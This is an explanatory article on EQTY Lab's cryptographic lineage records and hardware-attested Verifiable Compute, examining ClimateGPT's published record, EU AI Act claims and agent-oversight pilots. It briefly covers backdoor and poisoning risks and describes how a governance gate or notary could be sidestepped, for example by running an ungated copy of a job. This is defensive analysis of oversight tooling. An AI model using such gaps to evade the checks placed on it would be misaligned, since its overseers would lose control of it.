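# EQTY Lab: Verifiable Compute and Cryptographic Attestation for AI Governance

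## The company: origins, founders, funding and partners

EQTY Lab is a startup that sells tools for recording, certifying and policing what artificial intelligence systems do. Jonathan Dotan, a technology executive who also teaches at Stanford, founded it in 2022. Its main product, the AI Integrity Suite, keeps a cryptographic record of the data, code and models that go into an AI system. In December 2024 the company released Verifiable Compute, which ties these records to security hardware in Intel and NVIDIA chips. In March 2026 it announced a version for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It markets these products mainly to the public sector, life sciences and finance. The tools are also relevant to compute governance, which means overseeing AI through the chips and data centers it needs, because a regulator who knows how many chips a company has must still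 find out what they were used for.

Outsiders mostly have to take a developer's word for how it made a model. Suppose a hospital licenses a model that reads X-rays. The developer says it trained the model on properly licensed scans, kept the test scans out of the training set, and shipped the same version that passed review. The hospital cannot confirm any of this by inspecting the file it receives, which contains perhaps billions of numbers. In its announcement of Verifiable Compute, EQTY Lab (2024) calls this problem a "trust gap" and lists associated dangers, including poisoned training data and hidden backdoors. The company adds that 91% of organizations have suffered supply chain attacks. That is poor evidence of how often anyone tampers with an AI model, because the figure concerns ordinary software and the company credits it only to unnamed "recent studies".

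### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

EQTY Lab builds on three tools that are decades old. One is the hash, or digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The common function SHA-256 turns any file, from a one-line note to a model of several hundred gigabytes, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file flips about half of those bits, and cryptographers designed the function so that nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a training set while keeping the data private. An auditor who later gets access to the data can recompute the hash to check whether it is the same data. The auditor can't tell from the hash whether the data was any good or whether the developer actually trained on it.

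To sign statements digitally, the developer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the secret key with the hash of a statement to produce a code, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that statement. The check establishes who vouched for the statement, assuming nobody has stolen the key, and that the wording has not changed since, but not whether the statement is true.

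Neither tool proves when a record was made. A developer who regrets a record could delete it, write a better one and sign that with last year's date. A public ledger guards against this. It is a time-stamped log kept by many computers, so no single party can quietly rewrite it. Once a developer has posted a record's hash there, a later substitute will not match. EQTY Lab uses a ledger called Hedera. According to *RSAC 2025 Innovation Sandbox*, a profile of the company by the security vendor NSFOCUS, only the hashes of events go onto the ledger, and customers can keep the full data in private systems. However, the ledger holds only what somebody submits, so if a developer trains a second model and logs nothing, the ledger will show no sign of it.

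### From evidence files to AI files

Dotan had already worked with these tools at the Starling Lab, an academic center that authenticates digital photographs, testimony and other records. According to Starling Lab's *About Us*, Stanford's Department of Electrical Engineering and the University of Southern California's Shoah Foundation began the research program in October 2018 and gave it a dedicated staff in June 2021. The Shoah Foundation keeps an archive of filmed testimony from survivors of the Holocaust and other genocides, and it has an interest in authentication because deniers can now call any recording a fake. The lab's funders include Protocol Labs and the Filecoin Foundation for the Decentralized Web, which both promote data storage spread over many independent computers.

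The lab calls its method "capture, store, verify". At capture, the photographer's device or software hashes the image together with details such as the time and place, and signs the result. The lab can then store copies with independent hosts, so that losing or corrupting one does not destroy the record. To verify the image, an editor, historian or court recomputes the hash and compares it with the signed original and any ledger entry. Starling distinguishes provenance, authenticity and integrity. Provenance is the history of where an item came from and who has handled it. Authenticity means that the item is genuine. In the lab's usage, an item has integrity if any tampering would show and anyone can check it cryptographically, so even a staged photograph can have integrity.

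Much of this also applies to AI, because training sets, scripts and finished models are files that a developer can hash, sign and log, as a photographer does with an image. Starling Lab (2026) argues that the arms race to detect deepfakes is getting harder to win and that it is better to verify facts at the source. EQTY Lab applies the same reasoning to models. Its approach is to record what goes into a model during development rather than try to work it out from the finished model.

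Proving how files are connected is harder than proving that each one is unchanged. A photograph comes from one event, and a verifier checks whether the file has changed since. A model comes from a long computation over many files, and an outsider wants to know whether this code, run on this data, produced this model. Matching hashes for all three do not establish that, because a developer could sign the hash of a clean data set and train on a different one. AI developers also usually keep the records of their own conduct, whereas in evidence work the person who records an atrocity is rarely the person accused of it. EQTY Lab later turned to chip hardware to try to address this weakness.

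### Founders, staff and location

Starling Lab's staff profile, *Jonathan Dotan*, describes Dotan's more than 25 years as a technology executive, producer and investor, his master's degree in international relations from Oxford, and his fellowships at Stanford's Center for Blockchain Research and the Stanford Compression Forum. His 2026 speaker biography on Sched credits him with co-writing standards for Adobe and the Linux Foundation that OpenAI and Google use with their models. Starling's staff page still lists him as founding director, though Basile Simon now has the title of director.

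EQTY Lab also drew its engineering from Starling. In its March 2026 announcement, EQTY Lab (2026) identifies Yurko Jaremko as co-founder and head of Verifiable Compute. Starling lists him, by first name only, as its head of engineering. He joined Starling in 2021 and worked on the early versions of its capture, store and verify software, according to Starling Lab's *Yurko*, and had earlier helped found a technology cooperative called Hypha. EQTY Lab names no other co-founder in its 2024 or 2026 announcements. Ariana Spring, its head of research at least in 2024, had worked on humanitarian uses of blockchain at UNICEF and the software company ConsenSys, according to CoinDesk's *Ariana Spring*.

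EQTY Lab also says that advisers at Stanford and MIT, whom it does not name, took part in the two years of research behind Verifiable Compute. The academic ties are real and explain where the ideas came from. They are weaker evidence that the products work, because the Starling staff who know the technology best include the people selling it, and advice from unnamed academics is no substitute for a published test.

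Sources disagree about where the company is based. EQTY Lab issued its December 2024 announcement from Los Angeles, and Filecoin's job board entry, *EQTY Lab*, lists offices in Los Angeles and Menlo Park and a staff of 11 to 50. But its Abu Dhabi partner ADQ describes it as "headquartered in Switzerland". The likely explanation is that EQTY Lab is a Swiss legal entity with its leadership and much of its staff in California. It entered a 2025 contest as EQTY Lab AG, and "AG", short for *Aktiengesellschaft*, the German term for a company limited by shares, is a common ending for Swiss company names. NSFOCUS also describes "EQTY Lab AG" as having its headquarters in Los Angeles.

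### Abu Dhabi: investor, customer or both

The earliest outside investment on public record comes from Further Ventures, an Abu Dhabi firm that backs companies in finance, digital assets and related fields. Three investor directories, F4 Fund, IFN Investor and TeaserClub, list EQTY Lab among the firm's holdings in profiles titled *Further Ventures*. TeaserClub dates the deal to a "Venture Round in 2023". These directories are not strong sources and may draw on one another, but three matching entries make the investment likely. Its size, its price and the names of any other investors are undisclosed.

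ADQ, which was at the time one of Abu Dhabi's state investment companies and had $225 billion in assets in mid-2024, backs Further Ventures. Khan (2022) reported the fund's launch in *ADQ-backed Further Ventures launches $200m fund for start-ups*, and F4 Fund describes ADQ as Further Ventures' anchor investor. ADQ therefore probably acquired an indirect interest in EQTY Lab, but there is no public sign of a direct one.

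ADQ is also one of EQTY Lab's best-documented customers. On October 2, 2024, ADQ (2024) announced a partnership to speed up the adoption of AI across the companies it owned. Teams would deploy the AI Integrity Suite to govern ADQ's AI models. ADQ and four of its companies (the events group ADNEC, Etihad Rail, and the energy companies TAQA and Masdar) would also be the first in the United Arab Emirates to deploy ClimateGPT, a language model for climate questions that EQTY Lab had helped to launch in 2023. EQTY Lab had already worked with Masdar to set up the model to search Masdar's own technology journals, and ADNEC already had a custom research library for its sustainability team. ADQ gave no price or duration and did not mention an investment.

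ADQ also said in its announcement that the suite makes its models "reliable, secure, transparent". Dotan told Alomar in an interview for *ADQ and Swiss AI firm EQTY Lab partner to propel climate solutions* that users can verify where the training data came from and which code fine-tuned the model. That supports the claim of transparency, but it doesn't show how often the model answers correctly, and ADQ published no test results with its announcement. ADQ is also a customer with a probable financial interest in EQTY Lab, so its praise is weak evidence. The agreement's later status is unclear because Abu Dhabi moved in January 2026 to fold ADQ into a new state investor, L'imad, as Semafor reported in *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026).

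### The 2025 Innovation Sandbox and the $5 million

The only investment in EQTY Lab with a published amount came through the Innovation Sandbox, a contest at the RSA Conference (RSAC), a large annual cybersecurity gathering in San Francisco. Ten young companies compete on stage for the title of "Most Innovative Startup". The 2025 contest drew more than 200 applicants, over 40% more than the year before (RSAC, 2025). On April 28, each finalist pitched for three minutes and then took questions from judges, including the cryptographer Paul Kocher. EQTY Lab pitched verifiable AI agents but lost to ProjectDiscovery, which makes open-source tools for finding software vulnerabilities.

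That year, for the first time, every finalist also received $5 million from Crosspoint Capital Partners, the private equity firm that owns the RSA Conference. The conference described the money as an "uncapped" simple agreement for future equity, or SAFE. Under a SAFE, the investor pays now and gets shares later, when the startup next sells shares to professional investors at an agreed price. Many SAFEs cap the company valuation at which the early money converts to shares, so the early investor gets a larger stake if the company's value rises above the cap. In an uncapped SAFE, the money converts at whatever valuation the new investors set. Roughly, $5 million would become a tenth of a company valued at $50 million or a twentieth of one valued at $100 million, while a $25 million cap would give the early investor about a fifth in either case.

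The investment agreement creates no debt, and Crosspoint's only other requests were quarterly business updates and the right to keep its ownership share in later funding rounds, according to Novinson (2024), in *Crosspoint to Invest $5M in Each Innovation Sandbox Finalist*. Finalists had to take the money, a conference spokeswoman confirmed in SecurityWeek's *RSA's Innovation Sandbox*. Some people in the industry saw this as a way for Crosspoint to force its way into promising startups. Hugh Thompson, executive chairman of the conference and a managing partner at Crosspoint, replied in The Record's *RSA Conference to invest $5 million in sandbox contest finalists* that nobody values the startups until their next professional funding round.

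The investment came automatically with a place in the final, so it is evidence that the judges rated EQTY Lab among the best ten of 200 applicants, not that an investor studied the company, negotiated a price and decided to buy. It doesn't establish what the company is worth, and EQTY Lab has not disclosed its valuation, revenue or total funding. In its 2024 and 2026 announcements, the company describes Intel and NVIDIA as technical partners and does not mention money from either.

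Analysts at the research firm Forrester, who covered the final, gave the fullest outside judgment of the pitch. Forrester's *RSAC Conference 2025* (2025) called EQTY Lab and one other finalist, Smallstep, "game-changing in different ways", and credited EQTY Lab with support from major cloud providers that would make its technology easier to adopt. Some of the analysts had picked EQTY Lab as the likely winner while the judges deliberated. They thought most of the finalists' products looked "more like glorified features" than complete companies, and expected larger firms to buy the majority of the ten within 18 to 24 months and add the products to existing platforms. These judgments were based on short pitches and some knowledge of the market, and Forrester did not report testing EQTY Lab's software.

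Finalists are acquired fairly often. RSAC counts more than 90 acquisitions connected with the finalists of the contest's first 19 years. A sale would raise a question about EQTY Lab's independence, because the company helps outsiders check what others did with their data and machines, and the natural buyers include the cloud and chip companies that run or make those machines. Forrester's window opened around November 2026 and runs to about May 2027. EQTY Lab made its March 2026 announcement under its own name, with Dotan still chief executive, and no sale had been reported by early December 2026.

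## Lineage records and integrity certificates, tested on ClimateGPT

A lineage record is a signed list of hashes showing which data and code produced a model or output. EQTY Lab stores it as a manifest, a structured text file that software can read. An integrity certificate, which EQTY Lab calls an "AI audit and lineage certificate", is a checkable summary of a lineage record and of the policy checks that a system passed. Users can verify a certificate immediately in a browser or have it audited later, according to the company announcement carried by AIwire (2024).

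Both differ from the documents that AI developers already produce. A model card is a developer's written description of a model's training data, test scores and intended uses. It is easy to read, but nothing links its claims to particular files. An ordinary log lists what a system did, and whoever runs the system can usually edit it. A signed lineage record is much harder to alter unnoticed, but it does not replace an audit, in which an independent party examines the evidence and decides whether the developer's statements are true.

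### A worked example

In the X-ray example, the developer has a data set D of scans and diagnoses, a training script S and a finished model M. Their hashes, shortened for the example, are a1, b2 and c3, respectively. The developer writes and signs a record stating that "running b2 on a1 produced c3", then posts the record's own hash, r7, to a public ledger. An auditor who has all the files can then make five checks.

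| Check | Nothing changed | One row of D changed later | False label added before hashing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data set's hash is a1 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Script's hash is b2 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model's hash is c3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Signature fits the record | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Record's hash is on the ledger | Pass | Pass | Pass |

In the third column, somebody changed one diagnosis from "healthy" to "tumor" after the developer posted the record. The data set now has a different hash, so the first check fails. The auditor learns that the data changed, but not which row or whether it matters, since a corrected typo and a poisoned diagnosis would both fail the check in the same way. If the developer also retrains on the changed data, the new model will almost certainly fail the third check. The developer could write and sign a new record that matches the new files, but its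 hash would not be r7.

In the last column, the developer took the scans without permission and wrote "licensed from hospitals" in the record before hashing and signing it. Every check passes because a1 is the hash of those scans and the developer did sign that description. The statement that running b2 on a1 produced c3 could be false in the same way. This weakness led EQTY Lab to use secure hardware. The signature still makes lying riskier, because if the scans' owners come forward, they can prove who made the false claim.

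### The AI Integrity Suite

EQTY Lab sells tools for making and using these records as the AI Integrity Suite. NSFOCUS describes three main parts.

In Governance Studio, a compliance officer sets policy rules through a no-code interface, and the software turns them into automatic checks. If a system fails a mandatory check, a governance gate halts it and can alert the customer's other software, with ready-made connections to ServiceNow, Databricks and Palantir, according to AIwire. The gate's effectiveness depends on the rule and the information it receives. A rule that every data set must come with a license would stop a developer who left the field blank, but not the one who wrote "licensed from hospitals", whether or not that was true.

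Lineage Explorer draws the record as a diagram of linked files and steps. The diagram can show that a model came from a certain data set, but not why the model called one scan healthy and another cancerous. NSFOCUS therefore overstates what the tool does when it credits it with solving AI's "black box" problem and showing a model's inner workings. The diagram also doesn't display the data. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, the speaker explains that the manifest behind the diagram leaves out the details of the model and its data.

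Attribution Ledger records who contributed data, code or labor to a model, so that a customer can share revenue with them. NSFOCUS gives the example of Living Content, a creative platform whose artists can see how AI training uses their work and receive payment. A lineage record can help artists see this use by showing that a particular file was in a training set. Measuring how much that file improved the model is much harder, and hashes can't do it, so the parties still have to agree on a formula for the payments.

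### What the ledger adds

According to a Hedera case study, EQTY Lab's software gathers statements about individual operations into a manifest and anchors it by posting its hash to the Hedera ledger. The manifest itself can stay private. Hedera advertises more than 10,000 transactions per second and "predictable low costs" but gives no price. In 2025, NSFOCUS put the fee at about $0.0001 per message and said entries become final in three to five seconds. The fee may have changed since, but it matters little because one message can cover a manifest of any length.

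The ledger guards against backdating and also fixes the order of records, which can matter as much as the date. If the X-ray developer posts the hash of the test scans before training begins, it can't quietly swap in an easier test when the model does badly. But a timestamp only shows that a record existed by a certain moment. The files may be much older, and the descriptions in the record may still be false.

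### Who made ClimateGPT, and who vouched for it

ClimateGPT is a useful test case because its makers published a lineage record along with the model. The Endowment for Climate Intelligence, a nonprofit, released it on January 18, 2024, during the World Economic Forum in Davos. Erasmus.AI, a data company, collected the text. AppTek, a language technology company, led the training and worked with climate scientists on example questions and answers. EQTY Lab built the lineage record. ADQ, four of its companies and Hedera funded the work through a grant, according to the model's paper, *ClimateGPT* (Thulke, Gao et al., 2024).

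These roles overlapped. The public model card, Hugging Face's *ClimateGPT-7B*, has the line "Authenticated by: EQTYLab". The model's license lists EQTY R&D, Inc., apparently an affiliate, as its distributor, and a design agency's project page, Gladeye's *Endowment for Climate Intelligence*, lists EQTY Lab's founder, Jonathan Dotan, as head of the endowment. So the company that authenticated the model also helped to publish it, and anchored the record on the ledger of one of its funders. Anyone with the files can recompute the hashes, so the overlap is no reason to distrust them, but "authenticated" does not mean that an independent party vouched for the descriptions.

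AppTek's launch announcement, *Announcing ClimateGPT* (2024), states that EQTY Lab's technology "registers the entire AI lifecycle" on Hedera and preserves the model data on IPFS and Filecoin. IPFS is a file-sharing system that derives a file's address from its hash, so anyone who downloads the file can check that it is the right one. The file remains available only while somebody hosts it, and Filecoin, a companion network, pays hosts to keep copies. Filecoin Foundation's *EQTY Lab (Arc Collective)* also says the company uses both systems to anchor model data.

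### What the published record contains

EQTY Lab put the record for ClimateGPT-7B, the 7-billion-parameter version, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The items in the upload, *add integrity graph files*, include the starting model, training code, training text, the finished model and a dozen test results. Each item has an identifier derived from its hash, a timestamp, the public key of whoever registered it, a description and a link to the source.

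EQTY Lab seems to have assembled much of this record after training. Thulke and colleagues date the training to September through November 2023, but the entries for the main data sets are dated December 1 and those for the models December 9. Three policy checks, named "Ingestion", "Tokenization" and "IFT Creation" after steps in preparing the data, are dated early on December 2, five seconds apart. Their entries contain only hashes of the request and the result, so a reader can't tell what rule the software applied. A check that runs after training can't keep bad data out of the training run, though it can still hold back a release.

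The record is better on testing. EQTY Lab logged many of the tests as they ran, and the result of one, on judging climate claims, was recorded about six minutes after the run began. On December 9 the same key was used to register the finished model and, nine seconds later, the result of another test. A lineage record should provide this kind of link between a model and a score.

All of these times come from the makers' own systems. Only Hedera's two timestamps are independent. The links in Hugging Face's *update blockchain anchor to final data* show that the makers first anchored the record on December 2, 2023, and replaced that anchor on January 18, 2024, hours before the launch. The ledger therefore supports the claim that the final record existed on launch day, but it can't confirm which files AppTek used in September.

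The record also appears to contain a real case of a false label. It lists the starting model as "LlaMa2-Chat-7B" but links to the plain version of Llama 2, which Meta released for others to build on. Meta made the chat version by training the plain one further to hold conversations, so the two are different files. The paper and the model card both indicate that the starting model was the plain version. The record for the 13-billion-parameter model has the same mismatch. This is probably an innocent naming mistake, but EQTY Lab's own process didn't catch it, and it was recorded on the ledger twice.

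### The 300 billion tokens

AppTek's announcement contained a bigger error. It described a "groundbreaking" 7-billion-parameter model with "over 300 billion climate-specific tokens" (a token is a chunk of text, usually a word or part of one). The ledger's publicity, Hedera's *EQTY Lab Brings Open Source AI Integrity Framework to Hugging Face Community* (2024), repeated the figure the same day, and NSFOCUS repeated it in 2025.

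Thulke and colleagues count 4.2 billion climate-specific tokens in a corpus of about 280 billion, which they round to 300 billion. Climate text is therefore 1.5% of the corpus, and the publicity overstated the amount about seventyfold by calling the whole corpus climate-specific. News made up 194 billion tokens, and the rest included patents, Wikipedia and modern books, some of them fiction. The team chose its sources with climate, humanitarian issues and science in mind, which may explain the error.

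The difference matters because the large corpus produced the worst models. The team trained two 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on it, one with the climate text mixed in from the start and the other with it added afterwards. They made the main ClimateGPT-7B by training Llama 2 further on the 4.2 billion climate tokens and then on about 272,000 examples of instructions and answers. The scores below are weighted averages over climate tests, such as judging whether a claim about the climate is true. The score without climate text comes from a slide deck on the project, *Assessing and Improving ClimateGPT's Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), and the others come from the paper.

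| Model (7 billion parameters each) | Climate score |
|---|---|
| From scratch, climate text added afterwards | 42.1 |
| From scratch, climate text mixed in | 46.2 |
| Llama 2 | 62.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 68.5 |
| Llama 2 with ClimateGPT's instruction training only | 75.3 |
| ClimateGPT-7B (Llama 2 with climate text and instruction training) | 77.1 |

On one multiple-choice test with five options, both from-scratch models scored about 17%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. Each took more than 14,000 hours of processor time to train, compared with 157 for the climate training of ClimateGPT-7B. Thulke and colleagues had expected the from-scratch models to do worse, since Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, but had hoped that better data would close some of the gap. Even in the successful model, the climate text added only 1.8 points, and most of the gain over Llama 2 Chat came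 from the instruction training.

The cryptography could not have prevented the 300 billion claim, because the corpus has the same hash whether a press officer calls it climate data or news. The record did contain a clue, since its entry for the climate text is named "erasmus-4b", which fits the paper's figure of 4.2 billion. But that name is also just a label, and testing it means counting the tokens in the file.

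### Checking the record today

Some of the record can still be checked. The Endowment for Climate Intelligence's later file listing, *climategpt-7b*, includes the record, the anchor file and the 13.5-gigabyte model. EQTY Lab still offers Lineage Explorer for viewing such records. The company's Hugging Face page, *EQTYLab*, shows a current version running and an older one, marked "Legacy", inactive.

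Anyone can compare the published record with the anchor on Hedera. Checking the model is harder. The recorded hash appears to cover a whole folder, and the team changed some settings files after the final anchor, so a checker would have to rebuild the original folder exactly. With some work, a checker should be able to answer the question about Llama 2, because Meta distributes both versions and either can be compared with the hash. The record is most useful in cases like this, where outsiders can get the file and use the hash to correct the label.

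Outsiders can't get the climate text. Its entry has a hash and a link to private storage, but lacks the storage registration that the fine-tuning data and the models have. Outsiders therefore can't count the tokens, look for copyrighted articles or repeat the training, although many university labs could afford the 157 processor-hours. The makers may have had good reasons to keep a commercial web archive private. Still, "the entire AI lifecycle" overstates what the record offers, because outsiders can't check its central data set.

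The paper gives little attention to the lineage record, and its section on transparency doesn't mention it. That section reports how the team graded itself on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a checklist of 100 things a developer might disclose. The team gave itself 69, or 62 under a revised method. The paper's table of token counts did more than the hashes to expose the 300 billion error.

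### The claim of EU AI Act compliance

EQTY Lab and its partners also present these records as a way to satisfy the EU AI Act. Hedera claims that the records let organizations "prove compliance", and the speaker in the *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* talk offers "rapid compliance". The Act's strictest record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help diagnose patients, and a model that answers climate questions would not normally be classed as high-risk.

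Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works in use. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Annex IV adds technical documentation, which must cover where the training data came from and how the developer selected it, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. None of these provisions requires hashes, a public ledger or other cryptographic proof, so a company can comply with ordinary logs and documents.

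EQTY Lab's records could still make that evidence more convincing, especially if a regulator suspects that a company rewrote its files after an accident. But a lineage record like ClimateGPT's covers development, while Article 12 is about logging a system in use, so a customer would need records of both. Other duties depend on judgment, such as Article 10's requirement that training data be relevant and sufficiently representative. A hash can't show whether a set of X-rays includes enough women or children. It is therefore fair to say that the records help document compliance, but "prove compliance" is too strong.

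The legal pressure to buy such tools has also eased for now. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

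## Verifiable Compute: what hardware attestation adds

Anyone who controls a machine can use it to sign a false lineage record, and EQTY Lab's software development kit does little to prevent this. When a programmer marks a function in the code, the kit records it with its "declared inputs and produced outputs", according to the documentation page *Compute*. The programmer can also enter the hashes directly, without supplying any files. In the kit's introductory example, *Basic Workflow*, the user creates the signing key on the same computer that runs the kit. The kit would therefore accept a false record from the X-ray developer. Better software wouldn't fix this, because the owner of a machine can alter any ordinary program that runs on it.

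Some facts about a computation also can't be recovered after it ends. An auditor can recompute a file's hash years later, but can't measure how much energy the training used or establish where the machine was. Akkus and Rimac (2026) argue that developers have to capture such properties while the computation runs. EQTY Lab seems to have done much of the recording for ClimateGPT afterwards. With Verifiable Compute, it records during the run and ties the recording to chips that the developer can't easily alter.

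### Trusted execution environments and attestation

On an ordinary computer, the operating system and the machine's administrator can read and change the memory of every program. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the program's memory and blocks access from outside. An administrator can still switch the program off, but can't read its data or change its instructions without being detected.

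An outsider also needs evidence that the isolation is on and that the right program is inside, which attestation provides. When the TEE starts, the processor computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software loaded into it. The processor then signs a statement that lists the measurement, the firmware version and some settings, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor sends a fresh random number, or nonce, with each request, and the chip includes it in the signed statement so that nobody can pass off an old statement as new.

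The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the software that should be running. Changing one line of that software would change the hash. The comparison works only if the auditor already knows the right hash and has some reason to trust that software.

### From the processor to the certificate

Verifiable Compute runs on fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors connected to NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs, which do most of the arithmetic in AI. It builds its evidence in four steps.

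Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) put a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, inside a TEE and measure it. Developers can run existing programs in the virtual machine without rewriting them, but the auditor then has to trust everything in it, which is a lot of software.

The GPU has its own TEE and produces its own attestation, but Intel (2026) warns that a GPU alone is not a complete TEE, because it relies on the main processor to establish trust and manage the encrypted channel between them. NVIDIA likewise requires the GPU to be connected to a confidential virtual machine for this kind of attestation.

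Intel's software then collects both sets of evidence and sends them to Intel Trust Authority, an online service. The service verifies the Intel evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to a similar NVIDIA service, and puts both results into one signed token. A single request can cover eight GPUs. In principle, two genuine attestations could still come from different machines. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026) proposes a format for confirming that the processor, virtual machine and GPUs are cryptographically bound together. The profile is a draft for Microsoft's Azure cloud, not an adopted standard.

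EQTY Lab's notary signs the hashes of the inputs, code and outputs. According to Hedera (2024), the manifest that the company anchors on the ledger then includes the chips' attestations.

| Step | What a verifier checks | Who documents it |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX measures the virtual machine | The signature traces back to Intel, and the measurement matches the expected software | Intel |
| The NVIDIA GPU attests separately | The signature and nonce are valid, NVIDIA has not revoked the certificate, the driver and firmware match NVIDIA's reference values, and debugging is off | NVIDIA and Intel |
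| Intel's service joins the results | Both results are valid and appear in one token signed by Intel | Intel |
| The notary signs the hashes | The notary's signature is valid, and the files match the recorded hashes | EQTY Lab only |

The last step relies on EQTY Lab's own claims. In its announcements, the company describes what the notary records but not how it works internally, and the important detail is where the hashing happens. If a program inside the TEE hashes the scans as the training code reads them, and the signing key never leaves the TEE, the developer can't substitute other scans. If the notary signs whatever hashes the developer's software sends, the developer could get a false record signed. According to EQTY Lab's *Signer*, the notary is one of several signing options in the development kit, and the programmer connects to it through a web address. A buyer would need the notary's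 source code and its measurement to tell which design the notary uses.

Hedera also says the system meets Level 3 of SLSA, an industry scale for how well a software build resists tampering. At that level, a build's steps can't access the key that signs its record. Hedera doesn't name anyone who assessed the system.

### What a valid certificate proves

Chip attestation supports the claim that the environment is genuine, meaning that real Intel and NVIDIA chips, in their secure mode, started known software. This is separate from the claims that particular code ran on particular data and that the result is correct or safe. Chip attestation is the best-documented part of the system, and a customer could get it from the chip makers without EQTY Lab.

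Showing that particular code ran on particular data also requires the notary. If the notary hashes inside the TEE, the developer in the X-ray example can no longer train on other scans and then certify that running b2 on a1 produced c3. The design is plausible, but the evidence that the product works this way comes from EQTY Lab and its partners.

The system doesn't show that a result is correct or safe. A TEE will run a buggy script as written, and a model trained on mislabeled scans can get a valid certificate. In the FAR.AI talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Tina Morrison of EQTY Lab said that the company adds "proof of governance, correctness, and computation" to what TEEs already prove. "Correctness" is defensible only if it means that the chip ran the stated program. "Governance" can mean only that the software applied a particular policy check and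 the check passed.

### The governance gate

Hardware attestation could also reveal tampering with the governance gate, which halts a workflow when a mandatory policy check fails. On an ordinary server, an engineer can edit the rule or delete the check. If the gate runs inside a TEE and the measurement covers the rule, editing the rule changes the measurement, and the auditor can notice the change.

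A gate that only sends a stop command works as long as the other software obeys it. A stronger design would keep the model or data encrypted and release the key only to an environment that has passed the check. Kostal et al. describe a format for this sort of use, checking a machine before giving it secrets or keys. EQTY Lab did not specify in its 2024 announcement which design it uses. Neither design would stop a developer from running an unencrypted copy of the same job on a machine without a gate.

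A gate of this kind can also fail because of ordinary service problems. When NVIDIA's checking service is slow or unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token, and Intel recommends that customers program their software to retry. A hospital that put such a gate in front of a diagnostic model would have to decide whether to stop the model whenever an outside service is unavailable.

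### What Intel and NVIDIA contributed

Two versions of the December 2024 release give different impressions of who made the product. On the press release service Business Wire, EQTY Lab (2025) used a headline that began "EQTY Lab, Intel, and NVIDIA Unveil 'Verifiable Compute'", which sounds like a joint launch. On its own website, the company wrote that "EQTY Lab Introduces" the product and described it as "built on" Intel and NVIDIA technology.

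The website version fits the evidence better. Intel and NVIDIA supplied the chips, the attestation services and approving quotes from executives. Intel presents the joint attestation service as a product for all confidential computing customers. The notary and certificates are EQTY Lab's. Morrison described a project to "embed" the company's software on the next generation of chips, but probably meant only that the software runs on them. The processors listed in the 2024 announcement are standard commercial models.

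### The MindEye 2 demonstration

EQTY Lab's most detailed public demonstration of Verifiable Compute used MindEye 2, a model that reconstructs the images people have seen from scans of their brain activity. *MindEye2*, the paper that introduced the model, reports that it needs only an hour of scanning from each new person, while earlier methods needed dozens of hours. Brain scans are sensitive, so a laboratory might well want to prove its results without sharing the data. NSFOCUS describes EQTY Lab's brain research as a collaboration with Princeton University.

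In her talk on May 31, 2025, Morrison showed the lineage diagram for the model and said that EQTY Lab had verified the model's benchmark scores without rerunning the pipeline. She put the cost of verification at 10% of the computing cost. If that figure holds up, verifying a $1 million training run would cost about $100,000, while repeating it would cost an auditor another $1 million.

The evidence for it is thin. Morrison gave no measurements to support the 10% figure and named no outside party that had checked the result. She had recently joined the company after 17 years in the federal government, and she told the audience that this was "not my area of expertise". She also did not make clear which steps ran inside TEEs, which matters because verifying a benchmark run is much easier than verifying the training that came before it.

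Morrison said the record confirmed that the work ran on Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina. Attestation can establish the make of the chips, but Intel's sample GPU attestation, which lists the chip model, driver and firmware, has no field for location. The location probably came from the cloud provider or the operator, and a verifier would have to trust them for it.

### Blackwell and the 400,000-fold speedup

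In July 2025, EQTY Lab announced that it had deployed Verifiable Compute on Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100 and H200. SCAN, a British cloud provider, supplied the hardware and said it was the first infrastructure provider to deploy the product on Blackwell. Accenture's Brussels laboratory planned to test and deploy it for government and defense customers, with registration on Hedera.

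The company claimed a speedup of more than 400,000 times over unnamed "conventional methods" and published no test with the announcement. In its case study, Hedera calls them "conventional cryptographic methods". The comparison is probably with proofs of inference, which show mathematically that a model produced a given output without requiring anyone to trust the hardware, but take enormous amounts of computing. At the claimed ratio, a job that takes one second with Verifiable Compute would take more than four and a half days with the conventional methods.

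A ratio of that size could be accurate for some models and still mislead buyers, because the slower method gives a guarantee that the faster one lacks. Most buyers would rather know how much Verifiable Compute slows down an ordinary, unverified run, which Morrison's 10% figure at least addresses.

### Oversight of AI agents

EQTY Lab has since concentrated on AI agents. In June 2025, Hedera Foundation (2025), which supports projects on the Hedera ledger, announced plans to pilot government oversight tools with Accenture and EQTY Lab. That autumn, EQTY Lab launched a product called Verifiable Governance and Sovereignty on Hedera (Derrick, *EQTY Lab launches verifiable AI governance solution on Hedera*). It runs on NVIDIA's DGX Cloud and logs the actions of agents and their human supervisors on the ledger. It draws on AI Guardian, the company's tool for monitoring agents and enforcing policies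 on their computing.

At an NVIDIA conference in Washington, the partners showed a reference architecture, which is a design for others to adapt, and a tabletop exercise in which government staff practice supervising agents during an emergency or a cyberattack. Accenture was developing a pricing model in June and, according to Hedera, was still developing it in November. Neither Hedera nor the foundation named a government that was using the product.

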